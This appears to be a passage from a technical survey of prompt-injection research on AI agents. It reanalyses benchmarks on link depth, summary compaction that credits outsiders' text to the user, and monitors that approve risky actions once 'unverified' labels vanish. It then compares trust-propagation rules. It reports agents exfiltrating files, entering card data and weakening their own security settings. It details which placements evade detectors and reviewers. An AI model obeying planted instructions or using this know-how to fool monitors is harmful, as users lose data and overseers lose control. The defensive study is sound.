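*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced ReadSecBench, a set of 500 README files from GitHub projects with at least 10 stars, with 100 projects for each of five programming languages. One annotator inserted an instruction into each file's setup or requirements section, and two others checked that it looked plausible there. The instructions were meant to make an agent send a private file to an outsider or remove the traces afterwards.

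The researchers tested Anthropic's computer-use agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could run commands, use programs on screen and reach the internet. They counted an attack as a success only if the private data reached an outside server.

To study links, they put the instruction either in the README itself or in a document one to five links away. They tested seven objectives, with seven trials of each at every depth. Two objectives used system commands, three used an online document service and two used email. The table pools their results:

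| Links from README to instruction | System commands (of 14) | Online documents (of 21) | Email (of 14) | All (of 49) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 17 | 3 | 32 | 65% |
| 1 | 13 | 20 | 4 | 37 | 76% |
| 2 | 14 | 20 | 2 | 36 | 73% |
| 3 | 11 | 14 | 2 | 27 | 55% |
| 4 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 23 | 47% |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 21 | 43% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that one or two links make the agent less cautious and that deeper nesting then makes it more cautious, but the table does not establish either claim.

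### The peak at one link

Moving the instruction from the README to a linked page produced five more successes in 49 trials. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about -8 to +28 percentage points, so chance could easily account for it.

The uncertainty may be greater still, because the researchers may have scored several objectives from the same run. This would explain why uploading a file and sharing it have identical results at every depth, and why deletions of the uploaded file never outnumber uploads. If each of the three groups came from only seven runs, there would be 21 independent runs at each depth rather than 49. Counting only one theft per group, successes would fall from 15 with two links to 9 with five, a drop of borderline statistical significance.

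Kao and colleagues also charted the effect of depth using three samples of 200 READMEs each. They describe the same shape, with a peak at shallow links and a decline beyond two, but give no figures for it in the text. The decline is therefore probably real. The peak may be real too, though its size is unknown. It would fit Rehberger's impression that Devin was easier to mislead once it had left GitHub for the attacker's page.

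### Why success falls after two links

As in the help desk estimate, the chance of success is the chance that the agent reaches the document times the chance that it complies once there:

success = reach × compliance

If growing caution explains the fall, the agent reached the document every time and its compliance dropped from 73% with two links to 43% with five. But the same fall could occur without any change in caution. Suppose the agent always followed the first two links, then missed each further link one time in six, and complied equally often whenever it arrived. Starting from the 36 successes at two links, the expected numbers are:

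- three links: 36 × 5/6 = 30
- four links: 30 × 5/6 = 25
- five links: 25 × 5/6 ≈ 21

The observed numbers were 27, 23 and 21, so an agent that occasionally lost its way would have produced almost the same results as one that became suspicious.

One weakness of this explanation is that a constant loss of one link in six should also have reduced success over the first two links, and it did not. For the explanation to hold, the agent would have to follow early links more reliably than later ones. That might happen if it treated the installation as finished before reaching the deeper pages, or if it ran out of permitted steps, but the experiment did not test either possibility.

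Refusal rates could help show whether caution caused the fall in successes, since refusals should then have risen by roughly as much. Kao and colleagues define a refusal as a run in which the agent recognises an instruction as possibly unsafe and explicitly declines it. They plotted a refusal rate for each depth, but they give no values in the text and do not cite these rates as evidence of caution. They do cite refusals elsewhere, for instance to explain why the email tasks rarely worked. Their list of failures has no separate entry for runs in which the agent never opened a document, so such runs would presumably count as ones in which it ignored the instruction.

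Neither missed links nor caution explains the results for individual tasks well. With four links, system commands still succeeded in 13 of 14 trials, compared with 8 of 21 for online documents. If agents were only missing links, success should have fallen for all tasks together, because an agent cannot know what a document asks before opening it. A cautious agent would have at least as much reason to distrust a command that copies a private file to an unknown server as to distrust the online document tasks.

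The agent may also have arrived and complied, but failed to finish the task. Using an online document service takes more steps than running a command, and Kao and colleagues suggest that such tasks are harder to complete. In a separate test, another agent, OpenDevin, found the private file and issued the right command to send it, but its sandbox blocked the connection. A fuller formula would include the chance of finishing the task, but the table has too few trials in each cell to separate that from the chances of arriving and complying.

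### An experiment that recorded arrival

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, did separate reach from compliance, although "depth" in that study means the position of a tool call rather than a number of links. Rashidi wrote 20 office tasks, such as finding and summarising a report, each designed around a sequence of three tools. The injected instruction appeared in the output of one chosen tool. If the agent finished before calling that tool, the instruction never reached it. The results for GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, were:

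| Position of the poisoned tool | Reached | Complied once reached | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 18 (67%) | 60% |
| Second | 7 of 20 (35%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 20% |
| Third | 7 of 20 (35%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 10% |

Success fell between the first and second positions mostly because the agent reached the second one less often. If compliance had stayed at 67%, success at the second position would have been 0.35 × 0.67, or 23%, close to the observed 20%. The agent often answered the user after a single tool call. In one task, it read the week's meetings from the calendar and stopped, so it never opened the contact list that held the instruction.

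Arrival was the same at the second and third positions, but compliance was half as high at the third. Rashidi suggests that earlier harmless results give the agent a firmer sense of its task, which makes a stray instruction easier to disregard. But the drop in compliance amounts to only two runs. Rashidi also inferred arrival from the number of tool calls, which can be wrong when an agent calls tools out of order, as it did in one of the successful attacks.

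In the same tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, no attacks succeeded. When the instruction was in the first tool's output, the model resisted it in 11 of 20 runs and called no tools in the other nine. Rashidi warns against treating the zero success rate as a measure of security, since an agent that avoids its tools is also less useful. The same caution applies to any low success rate for a long chain of links, because the agent may refuse the instruction or may not get far enough to do its legitimate work.

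### The advice to allow one link

Kao and colleagues recommend that agents follow at most one level of links in documentation, which they say would greatly reduce the attack surface. Based on their table, this limit would have prevented 107 of the 176 successful attacks, or 61%.

That calculation assumes that attackers spread their instructions evenly over all six depths. An attacker who knew about the limit would use the README, where the success rate was 65%, or a page linked from it, where the rate was 76%. The limit would still allow the linked page, the attacker's best option. A ban on all links would block that page, but attacks in the README would still succeed 65% of the time, and agents would fail at legitimate projects whose instructions span several pages.

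Rashidi's proposal to clean only the first tool's output has a similar problem. It would have stopped 12 of the 18 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but Rashidi notes that an attacker could switch to the second tool. In file-reading tasks, three of four attacks from the second tool succeeded.

A better reason for a one-link limit is that it makes checking feasible. A person or a scanner could inspect a README and every page it links to directly, but not everything those pages lead to in turn. The check would have to cover the version the agent receives, since linked pages can change.

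### What detectors and human reviewers missed

In Kao and colleagues' experiments, links helped attackers most clearly by hiding the instruction from inspection. They asked several language models whether a README was safe, without examples or further guidance. GPT-4o flagged 90% of the files that contained an instruction, but only 30% of those that linked to one. The rate fell from 90% to 10% for OpenAI's o3 and from 80% to 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the three flagged a clean file. Every rate is a multiple of 10%, so each may rest on as few as ten files, but detection fell for all three models.

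A detector that receives only the README can check the link but not the text on the linked page. This gives an attacker a reason to use a link even if agents trust linked pages no more than the README. Some rule-based scanners flagged most of the linked cases, but they also flagged 70% to 90% of clean files. Installation guides are full of the commands and web addresses that such scanners look for.

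Human reviewers did no better. Kao and colleagues gave 15 people at a European university three READMEs each and asked them to mark sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing. None identified the planted instruction. In 40% of the 45 reviews, participants commented only on grammar or awkward phrasing. In 6.6%, they vaguely sensed that something was inappropriate but did not connect it with the instruction. One of these comments was about a line inviting readers to get in touch.

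The researchers presented the task as a review for clarity because they wanted to know what people notice without a warning, so the result does not show what a security reviewer would find. The sample is also small. Even if 18% of people given this task would spot the text, a group of 15 would all miss it about one time in twenty. The participants were mostly graduate students with technical backgrounds, not working developers.

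### TRAP and the first click

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on copies of popular sites such as Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. The researchers planted persuasive text with a link or button in places that an outsider could edit, such as a review, an email or the location of a calendar event. The user asked for something ordinary, like the details of an event. The researchers measured only whether the agent left the site it was working on, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked through to the attacker's site.

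The agents clicked in 948 of 3,780 runs (25%). Of the six models, GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 13%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 43%. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

Korgul and colleagues ended their test at the click to separate the agent's response to the first text from its behaviour on the attacker's page, and to keep the result from depending on how well that page is designed. They also regard the click as a security boundary, because the attacker controls everything the agent reads afterwards. As an example of what can follow, they cite Rehberger's 2025 attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Operator, in which text in a GitHub issue sent the agent to a page that collected private data.

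TRAP's click rate is an upper limit on the success rate of an attack that needs the click, because the agent must also comply with the page it reaches. If GPT-5 clicked 13% of the time and complied with half of the pages it reached, 6.5% of attacks would succeed. TRAP does not measure how often agents comply after clicking. In ReadSecBench, an installation guide gives the agent a legitimate reason to open further pages, while the TRAP texts had to divert it from its task.

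Small changes in presentation had large effects. In a controlled test on the Gmail copy, three models clicked buttons in 46% to 66% of trials, but ordinary links in 6% to 9%. Mentioning the user's task in the planted text raised the average rate on one calendar task from 3.3% to 18.6%. On the LinkedIn copy, an injection in the "About" section of the profile the user had asked about worked far more often than one in a random post. This may be partly because the agent had more reason to read the profile than the post.

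A low click rate was not always a sign of caution. Llama 4 Maverick clicked in 17% of runs, a lower rate than four of the other models, but it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks without an attack. In 639 runs across all models, the agent read the planted text and then used up its 35 permitted steps without finishing. TRAP counts a run as a success for the attacker only if the agent clicked, although the user also loses out when the agent gets stuck and leaves the task unfinished.

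### From a known forum to an unknown site

*Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an older experiment that tested what agents did after following a link. The researchers built a website for an invented refrigerator, with a form asking for credit card details, and wrote Reddit posts that directed agents to it. Anthropic's computer-use agent entered the user's card number and address in all 10 trials when it came to the site from a Reddit post, but in none of 10 when the researchers gave it the URL directly.

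Li and colleagues conclude that the attack depended on agents' trust in established platforms. The difference between 10 and 0 is far too large to be chance, but the Reddit post also contained an instruction to visit the site and complete the user's request there. Agents given only the address did not see this instruction. The result could therefore reflect trust in Reddit, the additional text, or both.

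Two further conditions would have separated these causes, one with a bare link in a Reddit post and one with the same instruction on an unknown site. The researchers did compare different posts and found that short ones with a plain instruction worked better than those with images or elaborate advertising. This suggests the wording mattered, but all the posts were on Reddit, so the comparison cannot show how much the platform contributed.

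They also began the recorded trials with the agent already at the post. The 10 out of 10 result therefore measures how often the agent followed the link and complied once it had found the post. To avoid disrupting real communities, the team did not place posts where ordinary searches would find them, so the chance of an agent finding one is unknown. The agent also downloaded and ran an untrustworthy file in 10 of 10 trials and sent a fraudulent email to the user's parent in 10 of 10, so in early 2025 the only obstacle to these attacks was apparently getting the agent to the attacker's text.

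### IssueTrojanBench

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026), a more recent benchmark, delivers the same harmful request to coding agents either directly or through another document. It contains 696 malicious versions of six genuine issues from two Python projects. The request appears in the issue itself, an issue comment, a source code comment, a PDF, an outside website or the text description of an image. When asked to deal with the issues, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop carried out the harmful request in 2,776 of 4,176 runs (66.5%).

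Daniel Vaughan's article about the benchmark, *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), puts the rate at 72.2% for each of the text routes, including PDFs and websites, and 16.7% for image descriptions. A link hop to a PDF or a website therefore made no measurable difference. The agents must have opened the linked documents nearly every time, unless they obeyed instructions in those documents more often and this made up for the links they missed. Opening nearly every link is plausible, since an agent that has to resolve an issue has good reason to read whatever the issue cites. It also agrees with ReadSecBench, where the first link did not reduce the attack's success. Singh and colleagues did not test longer chains.

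The type of action requested mattered more than whether the request was behind a link. According to Daniel Vaughan, agents installed a disguised package in 96.6% of runs, weakened their own security settings in 84.7%, created hidden scripts in 59.8% and overloaded the machine in 24.9%. Installing packages is routine for developers, which may explain why the agents rarely objected to it.

The rate also varied by model. It was 84.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex, 73.6% for GPT-5.4 and 41.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The product appears to have made little difference. Codex Desktop's rate of 79.2% is exactly the average of the two GPT models, and Cursor's lower rate of 66.5% is what one would expect if it ran all three models equally often. In the 1,400 runs where the attack failed, the model declined, either by refusing outright or because it distrusted the source, and the surrounding software blocked none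 of the attacks. Bagmar and Saraf, by contrast, found large differences between products running the same model, so the small effect of product here may be specific to the benchmark's tasks or settings.

Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* cautions that all 696 versions derive from six issues in two repositories, and that the researchers used a single wording for the developer's request. The overall rate is therefore less general than the large number of runs suggests.

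### Newer models

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) ran OpenClaw with five models from the first half of 2026 on a real machine with working email, chat and web access. Two of its attack routes required the agent to fetch outside material. In one, the agent fetched a web tutorial as background reading. In the other, it fetched or installed an attacker's code repository as part of a programming task.

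Instructions in the tutorial failed in all 50 cases for four of the models and succeeded in 20% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the repository attacks succeeded in all four cases for four of the models, and in two of four for Claude Opus 4.6. Zhao and colleagues say that four cases are too few for a reliable rate. Still, the difference suggests that a model can become much better at disregarding instructions in a page it reads and still run harmful code that its task leads it to fetch. In the repository attacks, much as in the 0DIN demonstration, the harmful behaviour was in the code, so the model did not have to obey any text.

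The user's request can also determine whether an attack works. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) planted instructions in files of a code repository and varied what the user asked for. Instructions in a test file succeeded in 51.3% of runs when the user asked Codex with GPT-5.4 to run the tests, but in 5.0% when the user asked it to fix a bug. The rates were 45.0% and 15.0% with GPT-5.5, and 12.5% and 2.6% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. An agent that has to run the tests is more likely to open the test file and to treat its contents as part of the job, but the success rates alone do not show which of these matters more.

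None of these newer experiments varied the number of links. *AgentRedBench* (2026) likewise calls attacks that pass from one connected service to another "largely unevaluated".

Developers publish some injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Zhao and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 used a private benchmark called ART, which grew out of a public competition with 1.8 million attempted attacks. The card also covered attackers who adapt their methods in coding, computer-use and browser settings. Zhao and colleagues mention no comparison by link depth. A single injection rate for browser use would combine results from pages the user asked the agent to open with results from pages it reached through other pages, so a developer could not use it to decide how many links an agent should be allowed to follow.

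## Experiments on how source information is lost in handoffs

An agent that follows a link can at least see the address of the page it opens. After a copy hop or an output hop, the next agent may have no such clue about where the text came from. It works from a handoff, which is whatever the previous system or agent wrote for it, such as a ticket, a stored note or a summary like the one the bicycle shop agent wrote for dispatch.

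A handoff can unintentionally drop a claim's provenance (who made it), its verification status (whether anyone confirmed it), or both, which can make the claim look more trustworthy than it is. A ticket form may have no field for the original sender, a summariser may omit the sender to save space, and an agent may pass on a stranger's request as its own task, as in the ServiceNow case. Several experiments from 2026 measured these losses, mostly without an attacker.

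### When a coding agent summarises its own history

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time. When a long session approaches the limit, a coding agent's software has a model summarise the conversation, and the agent continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, is in effect a handoff from the agent to itself. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and other agents use the summary in place of the full history, and that each later compaction builds on the previous summary. If a summary misstates who said something, the error can therefore persist after the agent no longer has the text that would have corrected it.

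Some agents get more help than others in spotting such mistakes. According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), the open-source coding agent pi is told only that it is reading a summary of the earlier conversation. Claude Code is also told that the summary may be out of date and where to find the full transcript.

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested whether compaction could make an outsider's words look like an instruction from the user. Dabirsiaghi, who works for the software security company Pixee, planted in material the agent had read a false statement that the user had approved a certain step. For each of nine coding tools, the study then ran the tool's own summarising prompt and method of preparing the conversation five times on each of three models. Another model judged whether each summary presented the approval as the user's own.

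| How the tool prepares the conversation | Tool | Summaries that credited the user |
|---|---|---|
| Merges all messages into plain text | pi | 15 of 15 |
| Merges all messages into plain text | opencode | 15 of 15 |
| Merges all messages into plain text | Aider | 15 of 15 |
| Merges all messages into plain text | OpenHands | 14 of 15 |
| Merges all messages into plain text | Cline | 13 of 15 |
| Keeps each message's role | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0 of 15 each |

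Tools that keep roles give the summarising model a list of messages, each tagged as coming from the user or from a tool. In a merged conversation, the model must infer who is speaking from the text alone, so it cannot reliably distinguish the user's message from a passage that resembles one.

The tools also use different prompts, but that probably doesn't explain the gap. When Dabirsiaghi ran Gemini CLI's prompt on merged conversations, which the real product does not use, the rate was between 46% and 62%, depending on the model. The 60 trials without a false attribution do not prove that role tags always work, since Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can outweigh its tag.

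The choice of model made almost no difference in pi. In a larger test with 72 trials per model, the rate was 69% for Anthropic's model, 68% for OpenAI's and 67% for Zhipu's. These rates are lower than pi's 15 out of 15, apparently because the larger test included passages that did not pose as the user's message. Pi's summaries credited the user with only 6% of those passages, compared with 87% of the ones that did. The model did matter under Gemini CLI's prompt. With the prompt's warning about injected instructions removed, the rates on merged conversations were 53%, 83% and 86%.

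Restoring the warning lowered those rates to 46%, 62% and 60%, though the first reduction is within the range of chance. A warning about outside text helps only if the model can recognise that the text comes from outside. For the Anthropic and OpenAI models together, the warning reduced false attributions from 28% to 3% when the passage was not disguised as the user's, but only from 79% to 69% when it was.

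### What the agent did with a false approval

Once a false approval was in the summary, it had the same effect as a real one. With each kind of approval, the agent carried out the step in 5 of 5 runs in sessions of about 26,000 tokens, and in 2 of 5 runs in sessions ten times as long. The agent never carried out the step without an approval.

Dabirsiaghi also ran the whole sequence in the actual pi program. In 3 of 6 sessions with the false statement, the agent refused the step at first, then carried it out after compaction. It did so in none of 5 matched sessions without the statement. This count excludes a sixth matched session, in which the agent ran the step before any compaction. Even if the statement had no effect, all three cases would fall among the sessions that included it about 12% of the time, so this test alone is weak evidence.

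An earlier safety review gave the agent some protection. In 30 runs, the history contained both a false approval and a careful review that rejected the step. In 27 of those runs, the summary presented the approval as the user's own, but the agent acted on it only once.

### A repair in code

The software still has the user's real messages when the summary comes back, so it can check the summary without relying on a model. Dabirsiaghi's check compares each statement that the summary credits to the user with both the user's messages and the outside text. If the statement more closely resembles the outside text, the software relabels it as unattributed.

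At the recommended setting, the check caught 77% of the false attributions and demoted 2% of 324 legitimate statements. A stricter setting caught 82% but demoted 9%. Requiring an exact match with the user's words was useless. Good summaries paraphrase, so this rule demoted at least 72% of legitimate content. The 324 statements came from only four sessions, and Dabirsiaghi did not test the check against attackers who knew about it, so 77% is probably optimistic.

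Preventing the loss is simpler than detecting it. A tool can keep the roles, or it can mark outside text so that it cannot pass for a user message. The second change should lower the rate in pi to about 6%, the rate for passages that did not pose as the user's. Dabirsiaghi reported the flaw to the maintainers of all five affected tools. The tests did not include Claude Code or Cursor.

### Whether "unverified" survives

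A claim can have a known source and still be unconfirmed. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) studied safety monitors, which are models that approve or refuse another agent's proposed action. Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable only with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to company data, and 16 routine ones. Each action came with a note claiming that it was authorised. One version of the note attributed the claim to a planning agent and marked it as unverified, while another left out both.

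Without the mark, approval of the risky actions rose from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 48% to 99.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Five of the 11 monitors showed a clear increase. The other six approved at least 65% of the risky actions even with the mark, so their rates had less room to rise. For all 11 monitors, approval rates for bare and verified claims were within six percentage points of each other.

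In a test of wording, labelling an authorisation claim as unverified reduced approvals of risky actions more than naming its source did. Qwen2.5-14B approved 98% of risky actions when the note gave the claim alone, 87% when it only attributed the claim to the requester, and 16% when it labelled the claim unverified. Llama-3.1-8B's approval rate fell sharply with either addition, from 60% to 19% with the source and 5% with the unverified label.

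The effect was smaller on requests that Hu had not written. Nine monitors judged 754 harmful prompts and 250 unsafe tool uses from existing benchmarks, with notes that always named a supervisor as the source. Dropping only the word "unverified" raised average approval from 23% to 30% for the prompts and from 63% to 74% for the tool uses.

Hu then tested whether ordinary handoffs lose the mark. In 60 summaries by five models, 10–13% lost it completely, and the smallest model wrote nearly all of those. Memory compressors, which shorten notes for storage, lost it much more often, in 36% to 90% of notes depending on the model (50 notes each). When Hu connected a summariser, a compressor and a monitor, approval of risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%, depending on the monitor.

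However, the same chain also stopped the monitors from refusing routine actions, which they had refused 47% to 100% of the time with the mark in place. The mark had made them more cautious about everything without making them better at telling safe requests from risky ones.

### Conditions that lose their force

Models seem to preserve facts better than the limits on how to use them. For *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 short workplace scenarios that mixed facts with limits, such as a note that a cause was unconfirmed or that a colleague had shared something privately. They asked four models for a one-sentence handoff of at most 25 words, and a judge scored how well each item survived, from 0 (absent) to 1 (intact). Facts averaged 0.97 to 1.00, but limits averaged only 0.53 to 0.69. The models dropped limits even though the originals averaged just 29 words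 and needed little cutting.

A condition can also stay in the text but fail to prevent risky actions. When Hu used a better summariser, the summaries kept the words about verification in 98% of cases instead of 59%, yet monitors approved 43% to 48% of risky actions. The summary often presented the authorisation as fact and moved the caveat to the end.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied handoffs in 1,296 simulated office tasks. A reviewer correctly found that an approval was missing, a model rewrote the finding as a handoff, and another agent chose what to do. That agent never took the forbidden action when the handoff included the full finding, but did so in 61% of 120 tasks when the handoff left the approval for it to sort out.

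Sun and colleagues then gave 64 handoffs, most of them already weakened, to two executing agents each. Restoring the full finding cut forbidden actions from 85% to zero. Telling the agents to check for authorisation cut them to 1.6%, but left the handoff just as misleading to anyone else who read it. The 85% partly reflects the experiment's design, because the researchers had instructed the agents not to let a mere caveat stop them.

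### Unsupported claims in five-stage pipelines

A claim can also change as agents pass it on. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) took claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted and sent each through five agents in turn. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although no one had verified the claims. They do not state the number of claims, but their percentages fit 500 claims with three runs each.

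| Pipeline | Same meaning after stage 1 | Same meaning after stage 5 | Same meaning after stage 5, with a provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model throughout (average of five models) | 74.7% | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Five different models | 93.5% | 31.3% | 95.7% |

In the mixed pipeline, unsupported additions grew from 6% of the text's factual statements to 59%. The largest change in meaning came at the fourth stage, where Mistral 7B processed the text and the share of unchanged claims fell from 79% to 42%. Because each model always had the same position, the drop could be due to Mistral, its place in the sequence or earlier models' changes to the text.

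The provenance record listed each claim's source, evidence and lack of support. Cao and Dou credit the record with the improvement, but it came with a fixed output format that had a separate field for the claim. This format may have led the models to copy the claim instead of rewriting it, and the researchers did not test it without the record.

The models also lost parts of the record. Mistral 7B returned it complete only 64.6% of the time, so at most 64.6% of the mixed chains can have preserved it from start to finish. The fifth stage could still have a near-perfect result because the researchers scored each agent only on what it had received.

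### Whether longer routes are worse

The evidence does not clearly fit a model in which each rewrite independently keeps a source label with the same probability r. Under that model, the label would survive k rewrites with probability r^k, so at r = 0.9 it would survive five rewrites 59% of the time.

When Dabirsiaghi compacted 18 pi conversations five times each, the same 12 credited the user after every round, so all the errors appeared in the first round. Cao and Dou's single-model pipelines also changed claims the most at the first stage. If each of the five stages had preserved the meaning of 74.7% of claims, as the first did, only 23% (0.747^5) would have kept their meaning to the end, but 62.7% did. Wording that survives one rewrite may be more likely to survive the next. The average could also hide large differences between models, with some changing almost nothing at any stage.

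In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues kept the final message identical and changed only the route it took between agents, using 120 tasks and four models. None of 27 comparisons showed a large effect, which they defined as at least 10 percentage points with a confidence interval that excluded zero. This suggests that the route mattered little when the message stayed the same, though it does not prove that the routes were equivalent.

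In another experiment, with 30 tasks, the relaying agents could rewrite the message. The researchers measured how often the system acted on a false approval. Under one approval policy, the difference in this rate between two of the routes was −33 percentage points for GPT-5.4, −17 for Claude Sonnet 5, 0 for Nemotron and +7 for Llama 4 Maverick. Rewriting helped in some cases and may have hurt in others. The routes differed in more than length, so neither experiment can isolate the effect of adding a hop.

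Sun and colleagues' most alarming figure has a similar problem. In 97% of 72 tasks, what they call multihop compression weakened the finding that approval was missing. But it changed the framing and format as well as the number of steps, and one model produced the whole simulated sequence in a single response.

The closest thing to a proper test is a three-hop experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which each agent saw only the previous agent's handoff. When agents received the full handoff, limits on how information could be used survived slightly less well at the third hop than at the first, but the difference could have been due to chance. When agents could recall only part of the handoff, the survival score fell by 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, both clear losses. The experiment used only 12 scenarios, and the larger losses depended on incomplete recall as well as the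 extra hops.

An experiment that isolated hop count would start with the same labelled claims and vary only the number of rewrites, keeping the model, instructions and final length the same. It would need two controls:

- software that forwards the text unchanged through the same number of steps;
- a model that shortens the text to its final length in a single rewrite.

The researchers would have to score the claim and its label separately after each step. Wang and colleagues found that later hops sometimes removed private information along with the rule against sharing it, so leaks fell even though protection had not improved. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) already separates compressing once from compressing repeatedly, but it does so for rules that an agent worked out for itself, not for source labels.

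### Losses from software and losses from models

The false attributions in compaction come mainly from the software, which has a reliable record of who wrote each message but discards that record before the summarising model sees the text. A better model could only guess who wrote what. The loss of verification status usually starts with the model, which receives the word "unverified" and leaves it out of its note.

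However, the software can also affect that loss through the task it gives the model. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B lost the status in none of 12 summaries but in 45 of 50 memory notes. The scenarios also differed, so the task may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is too large to treat the loss as a fixed trait of the model. The partial recall in Wang and colleagues' experiment was also a design choice in the surrounding system.

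Putting the status in a data field still leaves it dependent on the model if the model has to copy the field. Across 40 items, Llama-3.1-8B preserved the status every time when it was in ordinary prose, but only 10% of the time when it was in a structured field. Qwen2.5-7B did the reverse, preserving it 20–25% of the time in prose and 85–88% in the field. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) lists keeping source roles and approval limits through summaries as an open problem. Ordinary code could carry the status instead, so that the model doesn't have to copy it, which is the idea behind integrity labels.

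Unless code enforces a label, its effect depends on the model that reads it, even if the label is perfectly preserved. In Hu's experiment, Mistral-7B approved all 40 risky actions even though it could see the word "unverified".

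## Rules for reducing trust with each hop

Even if a source label survives every handoff and gives the agent a full record of who wrote a ticket and what relayed it, the agent's software still needs a rule for turning that record into a decision. Researchers have proposed several rules, some of them decades older than language models, and they lead to different decisions even in simple cases.

Two invented chains show how the rules differ. Every party has a trust score between 0 and 1. In the first chain, a stranger with a score of 0.2 writes a message, and a help desk and an issue tracker, each with a score of 0.9, pass it on. The second chain has ten careful parties, an author and nine carriers, each with a score of 0.95. In the formulas below, t₁ is the author's score, tₙ is the last carrier's, and n is the number of parties.

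| Rule | Formula | Stranger, then two good carriers | Ten careful parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score wins | min(t₁, …, tₙ) | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Scores multiply | t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ | 0.162 | about 0.60 |
| Limit of two hops | accept if n − 1 ≤ 2 | Accept | Reject |
| Lowest score, with an exception for corroboration | min(t₁, …, tₙ), raised up to a cap if independent chains agree | 0.2, or more with support | 0.95 |
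| Last carrier's score | tₙ | 0.9 | 0.95 |

Nobody proposes the last rule, but an agent in effect follows it whenever it treats a Jira ticket as the company's own text. This laundering error here gives the stranger's message more than four times the stranger's own score. Both the minimum and the product prevent it, because they let a later carrier lower the score but never raise it.

### The lowest score wins

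The minimum comes from Kenneth Biba's integrity model, which dates from the 1970s. Biba ranked programs and data by integrity and considered several policies. The strictest forbids a program to read anything below its own level, so an agent under that policy could never open a stranger's email. A more practical version, the low-water-mark policy, lets the program read the data but lowers its level:

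program's new level = min(program's old level, data's level)

The program can then no longer change anything above its new level.

Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model allows for labels that can't be ranked against each other. The bicycle shop might trust its courier about delivery times and its accountant about invoices, without ranking either above the other. Text that combines material from both gets the highest label that is no higher than either of theirs. Denning was mainly concerned with secrecy, where combining data moves the label up instead of down, but the same mathematics works for integrity.

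*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) applies the minimum to agents, using a single ranking of five trust levels. From lowest to highest, they are tool descriptions, untrusted tool outputs, trusted tool outputs, user input and system instructions. Tool descriptions rank lowest because an outside server supplies them, and a malicious server could alter them. Chinaei's software, ARM, records which data went into each tool call and where that data came from. A call's trust level is the lowest level among all the data that fed it, directly or through earlier calls. By default, ARM blocks any call whose level is below "trusted tool output".

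In one of Chinaei's scenarios, an agent reads an email asking for a $50,000 transfer, runs the text through a formatting tool and prepares to send the result to the finance department. A check that looks back only one step allows the message because the text came from a permitted formatting tool. ARM traces the text back to the email and blocks the message.

Taking the minimum works badly when small errors accumulate, because ten parties rated 0.95 get the same score as one. If 0.95 is each party's chance of passing on the message correctly, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of messages would arrive intact after ten parties. Raja (2026), in *Grading the Narrators*, makes a similar point about a text that goes through the same lossy step twice. The second pass does further damage but doesn't change the minimum.

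The minimum can also miss influence that leaves no trace in the data. Chinaei describes an agent that tries to read a protected password file, is refused, and then emails an outsider to say that the file exists. The message contains nothing that a tool returned, so the minimum alone would give it the highest trust level. ARM therefore adds a link from each refusal to the next tool call. Chinaei acknowledges that this will sometimes block a harmless call and may miss a leak that comes several calls later.

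### Scores multiply

Multiplying trust along a chain is a standard method in subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang set out in 2001. An opinion about a claim has three parts, belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. When an opinion arrives through a messenger, the recipient multiplies the opinion's belief and disbelief by their own belief in the messenger and assigns the remainder to uncertainty.

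Suppose the help desk has belief 0.2, disbelief 0.5 and uncertainty 0.3 in a customer's claim, and the agent's belief in the help desk is 0.9. The agent then has:

- belief: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- disbelief: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45
- uncertainty: 1 − 0.18 − 0.45 = 0.37

An unreliable messenger thus makes a claim less certain without making it more likely to be false. This is sensible for honest mistakes, because a garbled delivery date is weak evidence of the true date but doesn't prove that the original date was wrong.

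Multiplying the parties' scores assumes that each party adds errors independently. The handoff experiments fit this assumption poorly, because later rewrites did less damage than the first. A program such as a ticket synchroniser is also hard to score, because if it copies every word but drops the sender's name, it should get 1 for preserving the text and 0 for preserving the source.

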